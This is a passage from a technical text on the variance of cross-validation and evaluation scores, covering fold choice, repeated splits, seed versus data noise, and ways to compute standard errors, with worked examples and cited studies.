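Leave-one-out has the smallest variance in this example, although many textbooks and courses warn that its variance is high. The usual argument is that its training sets overlap more. With 1,000 photographs, any two leave-one-out training sets share 998 of their 999 photographs, compared with 800 of 900 in ten-fold cross-validation. The leave-one-out models are therefore nearly identical, so their errors should be strongly correlated, and averaging correlated errors removes less noise. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, list this argument among the usual heuristics for choosing the number of folds.

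The argument overlooks another source of correlation, which is stronger when there are fewer folds. In two-fold cross-validation, the two models have no training photographs in common, but each model is tested on 500 photographs, and all 500 losses depend on the luck of that one model. O'Connell and Speiser give the covariance between the losses on two photographs, leaving out smaller terms. If the training sets have m examples each, it is

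(number of shared training examples / m²) × V_train + (a/m) × C,

where a is 0, 1 or 2 and counts how many of the two photographs helped train the model that was tested on the other.

In two-fold cross-validation, m is n/2. Two photographs in the same fold are scored by the same model, so their covariance is 2V_train/n. Two photographs in different folds are scored by models that share no training examples, but each photograph helped train the other's model, so their covariance is 4C/n. About half of all pairs are of each kind, so the average covariance is (V_train + 2C)/n. In leave-one-out, every pair has almost exactly this covariance. The total effect of shared training data is therefore the same for two folds as for 1,000, apart from interactions and any change in the constants with training size.

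The remaining differences are small. O'Connell and Speiser prove that leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme, repeated or not, up to terms smaller than 1/n². They assume that interactions among three or more examples are negligible and that the sampling variance does not rise as the training sets grow. Under a further condition on the sign of a covariance between two kinds of interaction, one run with many folds also has a smaller variance than repeated runs with fewer folds and the same total number of model fits. In the normal example with 50 fits, the variance is 0.02062 for one run of 50-fold cross-validation and 0.02067 for five runs of ten-fold, a difference that would rarely decide which scheme to use.

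Simulations tested the theory on the kernel smoother with 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, using 100,000 simulated datasets for each total variance. The predictions used constants computed from their definitions, not fitted to the results. Across 51 combinations of metric, scheme and sample size, the measured total variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the prediction. Without the interaction terms, the predictions were off by as much as 23%. With 250 examples and squared error, the variance fell from 0.0243 with two folds to 0.0214 with five, 0.0211 with ten and 0.0210 with leave-one-out.

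### When the order reverses

The condition on the sampling variance can fail. In one of O'Connell and Speiser's counterexamples, the outcome is 0 or 1, and the model predicts the midpoint between the training mean and 0.75. If the true share of ones is between 5/12 and 1/2, the sampling variance rises with the training size, but the effect is tiny. When the share of ones is 0.45, their formulas imply that five-fold cross-validation would need more than 200 repetitions before its variance fell below that of leave-one-out.

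Nearest-neighbour classifiers are a more practical exception. In Efron and Tibshirani's experiments with them on small datasets, leave-one-out scores varied more than five-fold scores averaged over ten partitions. Leave-one-out has no split noise, so its extra variance must be sampling variance, which in these experiments was larger for the larger training sets. A nearest-neighbour prediction depends on a single training example, so the interactions are large and it is doubtful that the theorem's conditions hold. The old warning that leave-one-out has high variance has some support for unstable learners on small datasets, but overlapping training sets are the wrong explanation.

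The extra condition for preferring many folds to repeated runs can also fail, for example when a model is overconfident. Suppose 10% of outcomes are ones, and a model estimates this share from its training data and then multiplies the log-odds by more than 1.57, so it predicts about 3% or less when the true risk is 10%. Under the Brier score, the covariance between the two kinds of interaction then has the wrong sign.

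The number of folds can also matter more if the learner's settings depend on the size of the whole dataset. For example, an analyst might use ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and set the penalty in proportion to n, the total number of examples, but train on fewer. The penalty per training example then changes with the number of folds, and so do the three constants.

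Nachum and colleagues study the worst-case mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation as an estimate of the risk of the model trained on all n examples. This error includes bias as well as variance. They prove that, for every learning algorithm that minimises training error, some data source makes the mean squared error at least of order √k/n. Testing a fixed model on n fresh examples gives a mean squared error of order 1/n. They also prove that, for every k, some learning rule has a worst-case error of order k/n, which is no better than testing on a single fold.

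One of the main examples Nachum and colleagues use is the majority rule, which ignores the inputs and always predicts the most common training label. Suppose the labels of 1,000 photographs are coin flips. There is a 2.5% chance of exactly 500 of each. Removing any photograph from such a tie puts its label in the minority, as in Kohavi's iris example, so leave-one-out estimates an error of 100% although the true error is 50%. These ties alone add 0.025 × 0.5² = 0.0063 to the mean squared error of the estimate, about 25 times the 0.00025 from a test set of 1,000. Nachum and colleagues prove that three-fold cross-validation of the majority rule has a mean squared error of order 1/n.

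Their other extreme is a learner of linear functions whose risk changes greatly when it loses part of its training data. Using as many folds as possible is best for that learner. They conclude that no number of folds is best for every learner. Their lower bounds describe how the worst-case error grows with k but leave out constant factors, so they cannot show whether five folds are better than ten on a particular dataset. The bounds do show why results for smooth learners do not extend to rules that can flip when a single example changes.

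### The exception for AUC

More folds can increase the variance of some metrics, even for a smooth learner. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a random abnormal cell a higher score than a random healthy one. It is estimated by averaging over pairs of photographs, one of each kind. K-fold cross-validation usually pairs only photographs in the same test fold, because the same model scored them, so more folds leave fewer pairs to average.

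If 100 of the 1,000 photographs show abnormal cells, there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one abnormal and one healthy cell. Stratified ten-fold cross-validation puts 10 abnormal and 90 healthy cells in each fold, so it compares 900 pairs per fold and 9,000 in total, a tenth of all pairs. Five-fold cross-validation compares a fifth. The shuffle determines which pairs are compared, and O'Connell and Speiser show that the resulting split noise grows in proportion to K − 1 and is larger when one class is rare. The other kinds of split noise are larger when there are few folds, so an intermediate number can be best. In their simulation with 250 examples, the variance of the AUC was 0.00086 with two folds, 0.00077 with five and 0.00078 with ten.

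Leave-one-out cannot compute this version of the AUC, since a test set of one photograph contains no pair. The corresponding scheme, leave-pair-out, holds out one abnormal and one healthy cell at a time, which would take 90,000 model fits here. Paired k-fold cross-validation, which O'Connell and Speiser credit to Yousef (2019), needs fewer fits. It divides each class into K folds and holds out every combination of one abnormal and one healthy fold. Ten folds per class take 100 fits and compare every pair exactly once. Repeating ordinary stratified cross-validation also reduces this noise, because each run covers different pairs.

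### Measuring the gain from more splits

The results on split noise suggest that repeating k-fold cross-validation helps little, but Eve and colleagues recommend that researchers "split repeatedly" because, in experiments, extra splits made scores much more precise. They measured the benefit as a "sample gain", where a gain of 5 means that the average over several splits has as little test noise as a single split with a test set five times as large.

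To measure the gain, they drew many small study sets from each large data source and ran Monte Carlo cross-validation on each set, with 20% of the examples in the test part. They also scored every trained model on a separate benchmarking set, large enough to give the model's true risk almost exactly. Subtracting that risk from the test score left only the error due to the test examples. They then compared the variance of this error after K splits with its variance for single splits with larger and larger test sets.

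The longest experiment simulated a regression task 1,000 times, with 1,000 training examples per split and up to 200 splits. The table gives the gains. Extra-trees averages many randomised decision trees, and the random-features model is a ridge regression on 50 randomly drawn transformations of the inputs.

| Learner | Gain after 200 splits |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.8 |
| Extra-trees | 4.9 |
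| Small neural network | 10 |
| Random features | 15 |

The real-data experiments used 20 splits per study set. Three image networks and a vision transformer classified tissue patches for signs of cancer, and three language models predicted star ratings from reviews. The largest gains were about 11, and gains were still rising after five splits in every setting. Eve and colleagues regard this as evidence against the common practice of stopping once each example has been in a test set once.

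### When repetition pays

For ridge regression and extra-trees, the results agree with the imbalance penalty. Suppose every model makes about the same errors on a given example, whatever its training set. With a test share of t, the gain from K Monte Carlo splits is then about

K / (1 + (K − 1)t).

For t = 0.2 this gives a gain of 2.8 after five splits, 4.2 after 20 and 4.9 after 200. Eve and colleagues measured gains of 4.1 and 4.3 for these two learners after 20 splits, and 4.8 and 4.9 after 200. The limit is 5, because the whole dataset is five times as large as one test part. Much of the gain after the fifth split comes from evening out the test weights, which five-fold cross-validation does in a single run. For such learners, that run should reach a gain of about 5 with five models, so these results do not show that stopping after one run is a mistake.

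Neural networks and random features can exceed this limit because their errors vary from one model to the next. If one model misclassifies a photograph and another trained on slightly different data gets it right, testing that photograph with several models averages out part of the noise. Eve and colleagues allow for this by replacing t in the formula with what they call the redundancy,

ω = t × (correlation between two models' losses on the same examples).

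The formula leaves out an effect of examples that are in one split's test set and another's training set. Taken at face value, it implies a correlation of about 0.5 for a gain of 10 after 200 splits, and about 0.3 for a gain of 15. With a correlation of 0.3, a single five-fold run would still have a lot of noise that repetition could remove. The theorem about small split noise requires weak interactions between examples, so it may not apply to these learners.

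In a small simulation by O'Connell and Speiser with 25 examples, the split noise in the average of six five-fold runs was 0.6% of the sampling variance for the training-mean model and 2.8% for one-nearest-neighbour regression. This corresponds to about 4% and 17% for a single run.

Random seeds also contribute to the difference. Eve and colleagues' neural network and random-features model used new random numbers for every fit, so averaging over splits also averaged out the noise from the algorithm's own randomness. O'Connell and Speiser's theory leaves that noise out of the variance.

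The same mechanism probably helps explain why Efron and Tibshirani found that out-of-bag estimates varied less than leave-one-out scores. With 50 bootstrap samples, the imbalance penalty adds only 3.4% to the test part, and about 18 different models are tested on each example.

The total variance can fall by a smaller factor than the sample gain. Eve and colleagues subtracted each model's true risk, which removed differences in quality between models from their measure. The sampling variance in O'Connell and Speiser's theory includes the effect of drawing one particular dataset, which affects all the models trained on it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the laboratory's score from one split has a variance of 0.0008 from test noise and 0.0001 from differences between models. A sample gain of 15 reduces the test noise variance to 0.00005. If the other part did not shrink and the two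 parts were uncorrelated, the total would fall from 0.0009 to 0.00015, a factor of six instead of 15.

Training several times on one fixed split is a poor substitute for new splits. It averages out errors that depend on the seed, but not the errors that every model trained on that split makes on its test examples. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5, averaging more runs can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 2. If training has no random elements, repeating it doesn't reduce the variance at all, because every run gives the same result.

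### Deciding when to stop

A laboratory can estimate the redundancy from its own data after three splits, without training more models. With 1,000 photographs and 80/20 splits, each pair of test sets shares about 40 photographs. The laboratory computes the correlation between the two models' losses on those photographs, averages it over the three pairs, and multiplies the average by 0.2. A high value means more splits would mostly repeat the same information.

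Eve and colleagues tested this on 663 simulated configurations and found a rank correlation of −0.81 between redundancy after three splits and the gain after 20. Those figures are averages over many runs, but a laboratory has only one run. For single runs in another 243 configurations, the correlation between redundancy and the logarithm of the gain after 200 splits was −0.65 when redundancy was measured after three splits and −0.73 after five. Among the third of runs with the highest redundancy, none reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits. Redundancy is therefore better for identifying cases where more splits are a waste than for predicting a large gain. It requires at least about 20 labelled examples, and it does not work for AUC because AUC has no separate loss for each example.

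More splits can also change which system appears better, because they reveal occasional training failures. On the review data with 3,000 training examples, the language model XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher than BERT but sometimes failed badly, so BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy. Single splits ranked XLM-RoBERTa first in roughly 70% to 85% of runs, even when the test set was larger, because a larger test set measures one trained model more precisely but doesn't measure how often training fails. Averages over 20 splits ranked BERT first in 56% of runs, compared with 24% for single splits.

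## What the spread across folds, repeats and bootstrap samples measures

An evaluation usually produces many scores, one per fold, one per reshuffle and perhaps one per random seed. Researchers often report the standard deviation of these scores as the uncertainty of the result, but what that standard deviation measures depends on what changed between scores.

| Scores compared | What changes between them | Noise in their spread |
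|---|---|---|
| Folds of one k-fold run | All the test examples, part of the training set | Mostly test-sampling noise |
| Repeated k-fold runs on the same data | The division into folds, often the seeds | Split noise and algorithm noise |
| Bootstrap refits, tested out-of-bag | The training sample and the test examples | Test-sampling, training-sampling and algorithm noise |
| Bootstrap refits, one common test set | The training sample, often the seeds | Training-sampling and algorithm noise, inflated if the test set is small |
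| Seeds on a fixed split | The seed | Algorithm noise, inflated if the test set is small |

### Fold scores and test noise

Suppose the laboratory runs ten-fold cross-validation on its 1,000 photographs and the accuracy is 80%. Each fold score comes from 100 photographs, so test-sampling noise alone gives the fold scores a standard deviation of √(0.16/100) = 0.040. If the observed standard deviation is 0.042, the part left for everything else is

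√(0.042² − 0.040²) = 0.013.

It is tempting to read 0.013 as the spread between the ten models. But ten scores give only a rough measurement of a standard deviation. For approximately normal scores, the relative error of a standard deviation computed from K of them is about

1 / √(2(K − 1)),

which is 24% for K = 10. The observed value could easily have been 0.032 or 0.052, so the laboratory cannot tell the excess from zero. It would take about 800 independent fold scores to put an excess of this size two standard errors above zero.

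### How shared training data hides training noise

Even an exact measurement of the excess would understate the training-sampling noise, because the ten models train on mostly the same photographs. Any two models share 800 of their 900 training photographs, or 89%. For K folds the shared fraction is (K − 2)/(K − 1), which is 75% for five folds. Two bootstrap samples share about 400 photographs, or 63% of the distinct photographs in each, because a given photograph appears in both with probability 0.632² = 0.40.

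A simple model shows the effect of this overlap. Suppose each training photograph shifts a model's risk by a small independent amount, and the shifts add up. Shared photographs shift both models equally, so they contribute nothing to the difference between them. The variance between models from one dataset is then

(1 − shared fraction) × (variance between models trained on fresh datasets of the same size).

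With ten folds, the true accuracies of the fold models have only 11% of the variance they would have if each model were trained on a fresh set, and a third of the standard deviation. If models trained on fresh sets of 900 photographs had true accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.010, the standard deviation across the ten fold models would be 0.0033. Adding this variation to the test noise raises the standard deviation of the fold scores from 0.0400 to 0.0401.

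Fold spread is therefore informative about training-sampling noise only when the folds are very large. With a million photographs, each fold score would have a test noise of 0.0013, and a spread of 0.0033 between models would be detectable. The laboratory would still have to multiply that spread by three to correct for the overlap between training sets, and that factor depends on the additive model.

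Even in two-fold cross-validation, where the two models share no training data, the scores are dependent because each model's training half is the other's test half. A standard deviation estimated from two scores is also accurate only to within about 70%.

Duplicates within bootstrap samples increase the spread, while overlap between the samples reduces it. In the additive model, the duplicates make the risk of a bootstrap-trained model nearly twice as variable as that of a model trained on 1,000 fresh photographs. Because the bootstrap samples share data, the spread across them omits about half of this variance, which leaves it about right for fresh samples of 1,000. If second copies have no effect on the learner, the spread is only about 58% of the variance across fresh samples of 1,000.

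### Why one run gives no unbiased variance estimate

Even if the laboratory wants only the variance of the average score, without separating its sources, no formula applied to the losses from one k-fold run gives an unbiased estimate of it for every data source. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved this in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*.

Write eᵢ for the loss on example i when its fold is the test fold, μ for the mean of eᵢ, and m = n/K for the number of examples in a fold. The examples are independent draws and the learner ignores their order, so all the losses have the same variance and there are only two kinds of pair. Three parameters describe every variance and covariance:

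σ² = the variance of one loss,

ω = the covariance of two losses in the same fold,

γ = the covariance of two losses in different folds.

Losses in the same fold come from the same trained model, so their covariance, ω, is the variance of the true risk across trained models. When seeds are fixed, this variance comes only from sampling the training set. Losses in different folds have covariance γ because their models share training data and because each example serves as a test example in one fold and a training example in the others.

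The variance of an average of n losses is the sum of all n² variances and covariances, divided by n². The sum contains n terms equal to σ², n(m − 1) equal to ω and n(n − m) equal to γ, so

Var(score) = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n.

For ten folds and 1,000 photographs, the variance of the cross-validation estimate is 0.001σ² + 0.099ω + 0.9γ. The last term is as large as the first when the correlation between losses in different folds is only 1/900.

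Now consider any estimate computed from the losses. Bengio and Grandvalet write it as a power series and show that only products of two losses can be useful, since the other terms have expected values that do not match anything in the variance. There are three kinds of product:

E[eᵢ²] = σ² + μ²,

E[eᵢeⱼ] = ω + μ² for two examples in the same fold,

E[eᵢeⱼ] = γ + μ² for two examples in different folds.

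If the estimate puts total weights of a, b and c on these three kinds, its expected value is

a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²).

The weights must be a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n to match the variance for all values of σ², ω and γ, and these add up to 1. But the variance formula contains no μ², so the μ² terms must cancel, which requires a + b + c = 0. No set of weights meets both conditions.

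With the weights that match σ², ω and γ, the estimate is the square of the score, which is 0.04 for an error rate of 0.20. The estimate's expected value is the variance plus μ². The laboratory would need to subtract μ², but its only information about μ is the score itself. This is the same problem as estimating a variance from a single observation. Leave-one-out has no pairs within a fold, so b = 0, but the other two weights still add up to 1. Reshuffling and rerunning does not help, because the new losses come from the same examples and so are not an independent second observation.

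The common estimate, which divides the variance of the K fold scores by K, has an expected value of exactly

Var(score) − γ.

The variance estimate computed from the fold scores is too small whenever γ is positive. Subtracting the test noise from the fold scores' variance similarly estimates ω − γ instead of ω, and the result can be negative. Bengio and Grandvalet showed that γ can lie anywhere from slightly below zero up to σ², so no general bound keeps the bias small.

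The theorem does not cover every resampling scheme. In *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators*, Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013) study the average loss over all possible divisions into a training set of g examples and a test set. They prove that an unbiased estimate of its variance exists if n is at least 2g + 2. Each loss needs g training examples and one test example, so 2g + 2 examples are enough for two losses that share no examples. The product of two such losses has an expected value of μ², which k-fold cross-validation cannot supply. With 1,000 photographs, the laboratory could therefore train on at most 499. Fuchs and colleagues also require a learner with no random elements, and in practice the laboratory would have to approximate the average with a large random selection of divisions.

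### How far the naive estimates fall short

Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three components by simulation, using least-squares regression with 30 inputs. They first gave the learner ten independent training sets and ten independent test sets, and repeated this 100,000 times. An estimate that treated all the test losses as independent was far too low, even with large samples, because it ignored ω. The ten scores shared no data, so γ was zero and their variance divided by ten was an unbiased estimate of the variance of their mean.

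They then ran ten-fold cross-validation on a single sample. With well-behaved data, γ contributed a large part of the variance when samples were small, but almost all of it came from σ² when samples were large, because every training set led to nearly the same model. In a second version, 5% of the examples had inputs and noise ten times as spread out as the rest, and γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 examples for each fitted parameter. When the two contributions are equal and ω adds little, the fold-based estimate captures about half of the variance, so the standard error is about 30% too small.

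In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) found a similar shortfall for a linear classifier with about 75% accuracy. He simulated 1,000 datasets of each size, cross-validated the classifier on each, and compared the score with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. The table gives the range, in plus or minus percentage points, that should contain 90% of the errors.

| Examples | Leave-one-out, from the spread | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 random splits, from the spread | 50 random splits, actual |
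|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.8 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 300 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Overall, the naive range was 0.73 times as wide as the actual range for leave-one-out and 0.26 times as wide for the repeated splits. The second figure is lower because 50 splits with 20 test examples each produce 1,000 losses from only 100 examples, and the naive formula treats these losses as independent. More splits would narrow the naive range further but hardly change the actual error.

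To find out where the errors came from, Varoquaux replaced the classifier with the best possible rule for the simulated data. This rule learns nothing from the sample, so its score varies only with the test examples. The errors were very similar to the trained classifier's, and he attributed the spread to test-sampling noise. But his figures leave some room for other causes. For 100 examples, the binomial formula gives a range of about 7 points, compared with 10.3 for leave-one-out and 8.1 for the repeated splits. Test noise would then explain roughly half of the squared error for leave-one-out and three quarters for the repeated splits.

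### Repeated runs on the same data

Repeated k-fold runs all use the same 1,000 photographs, so their spread doesn't measure training-sampling noise and can be very small. For the model that predicts the training mean, with 100 examples, the ten-fold score varies across reshuffles with a standard deviation of about 0.01, while its standard error is 0.144. Reporting 0.01 as the uncertainty would make the result look about 15 times as precise as it is. A large spread across runs suggests that the learner is unstable and that averaging more runs would help.

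### Seeds on a fixed split

If the laboratory keeps one split and retrains with different seeds, the test examples stay the same, but the finite test set still adds noise to the spread. Two equally good networks make mistakes on different photographs, and one of them will happen to make fewer on the 200 in the test set, so their measured accuracies differ.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much accuracy varies with the training seed on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes with 10,000 test images. He trained the same network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the training data, the average accuracy was 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test images in half. The quarter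 of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image i. If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, its test error has variance

(1/n²) × [ ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ) ].

For the 64-pass networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the observed 0.149. The remainder, √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points, estimates the standard deviation of the networks' true risks. The variance of the true risks is therefore about a twentieth of the variance of the test scores.

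The seeds also fail to show most of the ordinary test-sampling noise. By the binomial formula, a single network with an accuracy of 94.42% has a standard error of 0.23 points on 10,000 images. The 0.145 points from independent mistakes account for about 40% of that variance. The other 60% arises because some images are harder than others, and another 10,000 images might have been harder on average. Retraining on the same test images never reveals this part. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same division for language models, which can give different answers each time they receive the same question:

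total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Prediction variance comes from different answers to the same questions, and Wang includes the effects of training seeds in it. Data variance comes from the choice of questions. A model that always gives the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions and gets half right has no prediction variance. But its number of right answers would vary across different sets of 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 52 from another model is no evidence that the other model is better.

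Jordan found that the spread in true risk is not always small when the training and test distributions differ or when training is unstable. After only four passes through the data, for example, the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 0.56 points against a prediction of 0.22, so most of the spread reflected real differences in quality. The same was true for fine-tuning the large version of the language model BERT, but not the base version. Retraining several times and keeping the best model is therefore sensible for the large version but only overfits the validation data for the base version.

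### Bootstrap refits on a common test set

The spread of out-of-bag scores across bootstrap refits includes test noise, because each model is scored on its own set of examples. With about 368 out-of-bag photographs and an accuracy of 80%, test noise alone gives a standard deviation of 0.021. Scoring all the models on one separate test set removes the variation that arises when some models get easier examples, but the effect that Jordan measured remains.

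Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied nine chemistry datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten small neural networks on independent bootstrap samples of the training set and scored all ten on the same test molecules. The accuracies of two networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, while 8.0% to 21.8% of the individual predictions changed class.

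A short calculation shows how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the limited test set. Let d be the share of test examples on which exactly one of two models is right, and m the number of test examples. If the two models have the same true risk and the disputed examples fall to one or the other independently, the gap between their accuracies has

standard deviation = √(d/m).

On BACE, a two-class dataset with 242 test molecules, 16.1% of predictions changed. The formula gives a standard deviation of 2.6 points and an average absolute gap of 2.1 points. Prastalo and Jablonka observed an average gap of 1.8 points, so these accuracies are no evidence that the networks differ in true risk. On AMES, which has 1,164 test molecules, 15.2% of predictions changed. The formula gives an average gap of 0.9 points, but the observed gap was 1.6. That excess corresponds to a standard deviation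 of about 1.2 points in the networks' true accuracies, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only ten networks.

The experiment also separates the effect of the training sample on individual predictions from the effect of the seed. Averaging five networks trained on five bootstrap samples cut the share of changed predictions by 40% to 54% on every dataset. Averaging five networks that shared a bootstrap sample and differed only in their seeds gave no consistent reduction. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the training data, and varying only the seeds would have missed it.

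### Designs that isolate training noise

Measuring training-sampling noise directly requires one large test set and training sets that share no examples, since shared examples would hide some of the differences between the models. The laboratory could set aside 400 photographs for testing and divide the other 600 into six training sets of 100. But this would measure the noise for training sets of 100 photographs, and the laboratory wants to know it for 900 or 1,000. The noise usually shrinks as the training set grows, by an unknown amount. A standard deviation estimated from six models is also accurate only to within about 32%.

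Resampling the training set and scoring every model on a common test set keeps the training size realistic. Its main weakness is that all the resamples come from one pool, so the spread in scores depends on how the learner responds to overlap and duplicates. Drawing many fresh training sets of full size requires a very large data source, like the one Eve and colleagues had.

In both designs, the test set adds a variance of about d/(2m) to each model's score, where m is the number of test photographs and d is the fraction that exactly one of two models gets right. If d is 10% and m is 200, the added standard deviation is 0.016, which would obscure a true spread of 0.010. Reducing it to 0.003 takes about 5,600 photographs. The laboratory can also estimate the added variance from the models' disagreements and subtract it, although the difference between two noisy variances is also noisy. It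 can remove algorithm noise as well by training on each set with several seeds and subtracting the variance between seeds.

### Measured seed noise and data noise

In a 2021 study, Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data caused much more variation in performance than changing seeds. They also found that the total noise was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next on the same benchmarks.

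More recent measurements show that the spread across seeds can be larger or smaller than the spread across bootstrap samples of the test set. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained nine kinds of model on text tasks with 100 seeds each and compared the two spreads, using 100 bootstrap samples. The table gives some of the standard deviations of accuracy.

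| Task and model | Across 100 seeds | Test-set bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, support vector machine | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sentiment, random forest | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 0.065 | 0.005 |
| Sentiment, XLNet | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| Fake news, BERT | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Fake news, RoBERTa | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Yes/no questions, BART | 0.109 | 0.014 |
| Yes/no questions, T5 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

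The BERT model in the sentiment bootstrap had an accuracy of 0.96, while the average over 100 seeds was 0.88. Bootstrapping that one model's test results did not reveal that it was a lucky run. Conversely, for the older statistical methods, a seed spread of zero would wrongly suggest a perfectly precise score. The largest seed spreads probably reflect failed training runs. Yuan and Zobel used fixed training settings without tuning them for each model, and Jordan cites earlier work suggesting that gradually increasing the learning rate and training for longer can reduce such instability in BERT. Yuan and Zobel's results are therefore better evidence about untuned fine-tuning than about transformers in general.

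Fine-tuning a current language model can also be noisy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of the benchmark. The runs differed only in the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data.

When the test set is very large, nearly all of the spread across seeds reflects real differences in risk. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) describes five training runs of a 50-million-parameter language model whose validation loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds. Subtracting the estimated test noise lowered it only to 0.00267. With five runs, the standard deviation is uncertain by about 35%, but test noise was clearly a small part of the spread.

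The variances measured by changing one random seed at a time do not add up to the variance from changing them all. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 paper on training with limited data, five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Changing both gave 0.0082, whereas independent effects would have given 0.0105. With five runs per setting, that difference could be due to chance. But Jordan, repeating an earlier experiment, also found that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce the full amount of disagreement between runs if training is long enough.

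This matters when a program's seed does not control every source of randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the starting weights of an image-and-text model but not the order of its training data, so the reported standard deviations cover only part of the algorithm noise. The missing part may be small if the effects of starting weights and data order overlap as much as they did in the language-model runs.

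Retraining a large language model even a few times can cost too much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) instead proposes measuring how much benchmark scores vary across the last few saved versions of a model from a single training run. Those versions share their starting weights, training data and test questions, so their spread doesn't include noise from sampling the training data or choosing the questions.

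Seed noise also depends on the metric. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which a verification program can prove that small changes will not alter a network's prediction. This share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds. For comparison, the paper cites a standard deviation of 0.1 points in the accuracy of a standard image network across 50 seeds.

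## Computing a standard error from cross-validation

A standard error for a cross-validation score should include the noise from the test examples and, if the target is the expected risk, the noise from the training examples. No estimate computed from the losses of one k-fold run is unbiased for every data source, so each method requires either an assumption about the learner or extra trained models. The method that needs the least computation uses only losses the laboratory already has, while the one that needs the most takes thousands of model fits.

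### Pooling the losses from one run

1. Run K-fold cross-validation and keep the loss on each of the n examples.
2. Compute the standard deviation s of all n losses together, ignoring which fold each came from.
3. Report the 95% interval

score ± 1.96 × s/√n.

For accuracy, s² is a(1 − a), where a is the cross-validated accuracy. With 80% accuracy on 1,000 photographs, the standard error is 0.0126, and the interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. This is the binomial formula for one model tested on 1,000 fresh photographs, but the laboratory trained ten models and tested each on 100.

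Bayle and colleagues proved that, if the learner is stable, the interval is valid in large samples for the average risk of the K models fitted in the run. The score minus that average risk is the mean of n deviations, each equal to the loss on one example minus the risk of the model tested on it. A deviation depends on both the test example and the model's training set, but if replacing one training example hardly changes it, it is almost the same for every training set and so depends almost entirely on the test example. The n test examples are independent draws, so the deviations behave like independent draws, and the central limit theorem applies to their mean.

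The condition concerns the loss stability γ, which is the mean squared change in a deviation when one training example is replaced. It has to shrink faster than σ²/n, where σ² is the variance that the test example alone contributes to a loss. At any sample size, the part of the variance that the argument neglects is at most

(3/2) × (1 − 1/K) × nγ,

on a scale where the main part is σ². Suppose that replacing one training photograph changes whether the model is right on one new photograph in 100,000. Then γ is about 0.00001 and the bound is 0.0135, which is small beside a σ² of about 0.16. If it changes one in 10,000, the bound is 0.135 and guarantees very little. Bayle and colleagues cite results that put γ at order 1/n² for stochastic gradient descent and for minimising a strongly convex loss, which easily meets the condition. With a fixed number of folds, a weaker condition is enough: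 the deviations must settle down as the training set grows.

A variant measures the spread of the losses around their own fold's average rather than around the overall score. Bayle and colleagues got nearly identical results from the two versions. Only the version that uses the overall score works for leave-one-out, where each fold has a single loss.

They tested the method on data about particle collisions and flight delays, drawing 500 samples at each of several sizes from 700 to 11,000. The learners were random forests, neural networks and penalised linear models, with strong penalties and shallow trees chosen to keep them stable. The pooled intervals contained their target about 95% of the time and were narrower than those of every other method tested. When they weakened the penalties and deepened the trees, the intervals for a single learner's error remained good, because the ordinary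 variance of the losses was still much larger than the effect of the instability. Intervals with a guarantee at every sample size exist, but in a ridge regression test the narrowest was 91 times as wide as the widest pooled interval.

### What pooling leaves out

When the target is the expected risk, the error of the score has two parts:

score − expected risk = (score − average risk of the K models) + (average risk of the K models − expected risk).

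In large samples the variance of the first part is V_test/n, which the pooled losses estimate. The second part has variance V_train/n, because another dataset would have produced better or worse models, and the covariance between the parts is C/n. The pooled standard error therefore misses

(V_train + 2C)/n,

as O'Connell and Speiser show. It vanishes in large samples for a learner scored by the smooth loss that it minimises. In their Brier-score simulation, it was large enough to make the pooled standard error 26% too small, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the expected risk about 85% of the time. In the squared-error simulation, where the term was negative, the pooled standard error would be about 22% too large.

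Accuracy is not a smooth loss, so a classifier never minimises it directly. Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, simulated linear discriminant analysis with two-fold cross-validation. For one of their two data sources, n times the variance of the cross-validated accuracy was 1.13 with 160 examples and 0.33 with 5,120. The variance of a loss that is 0 or 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so a standard error from the pooled losses would have been less than half the true value with 160 examples and at least 13% too low with 5,120.

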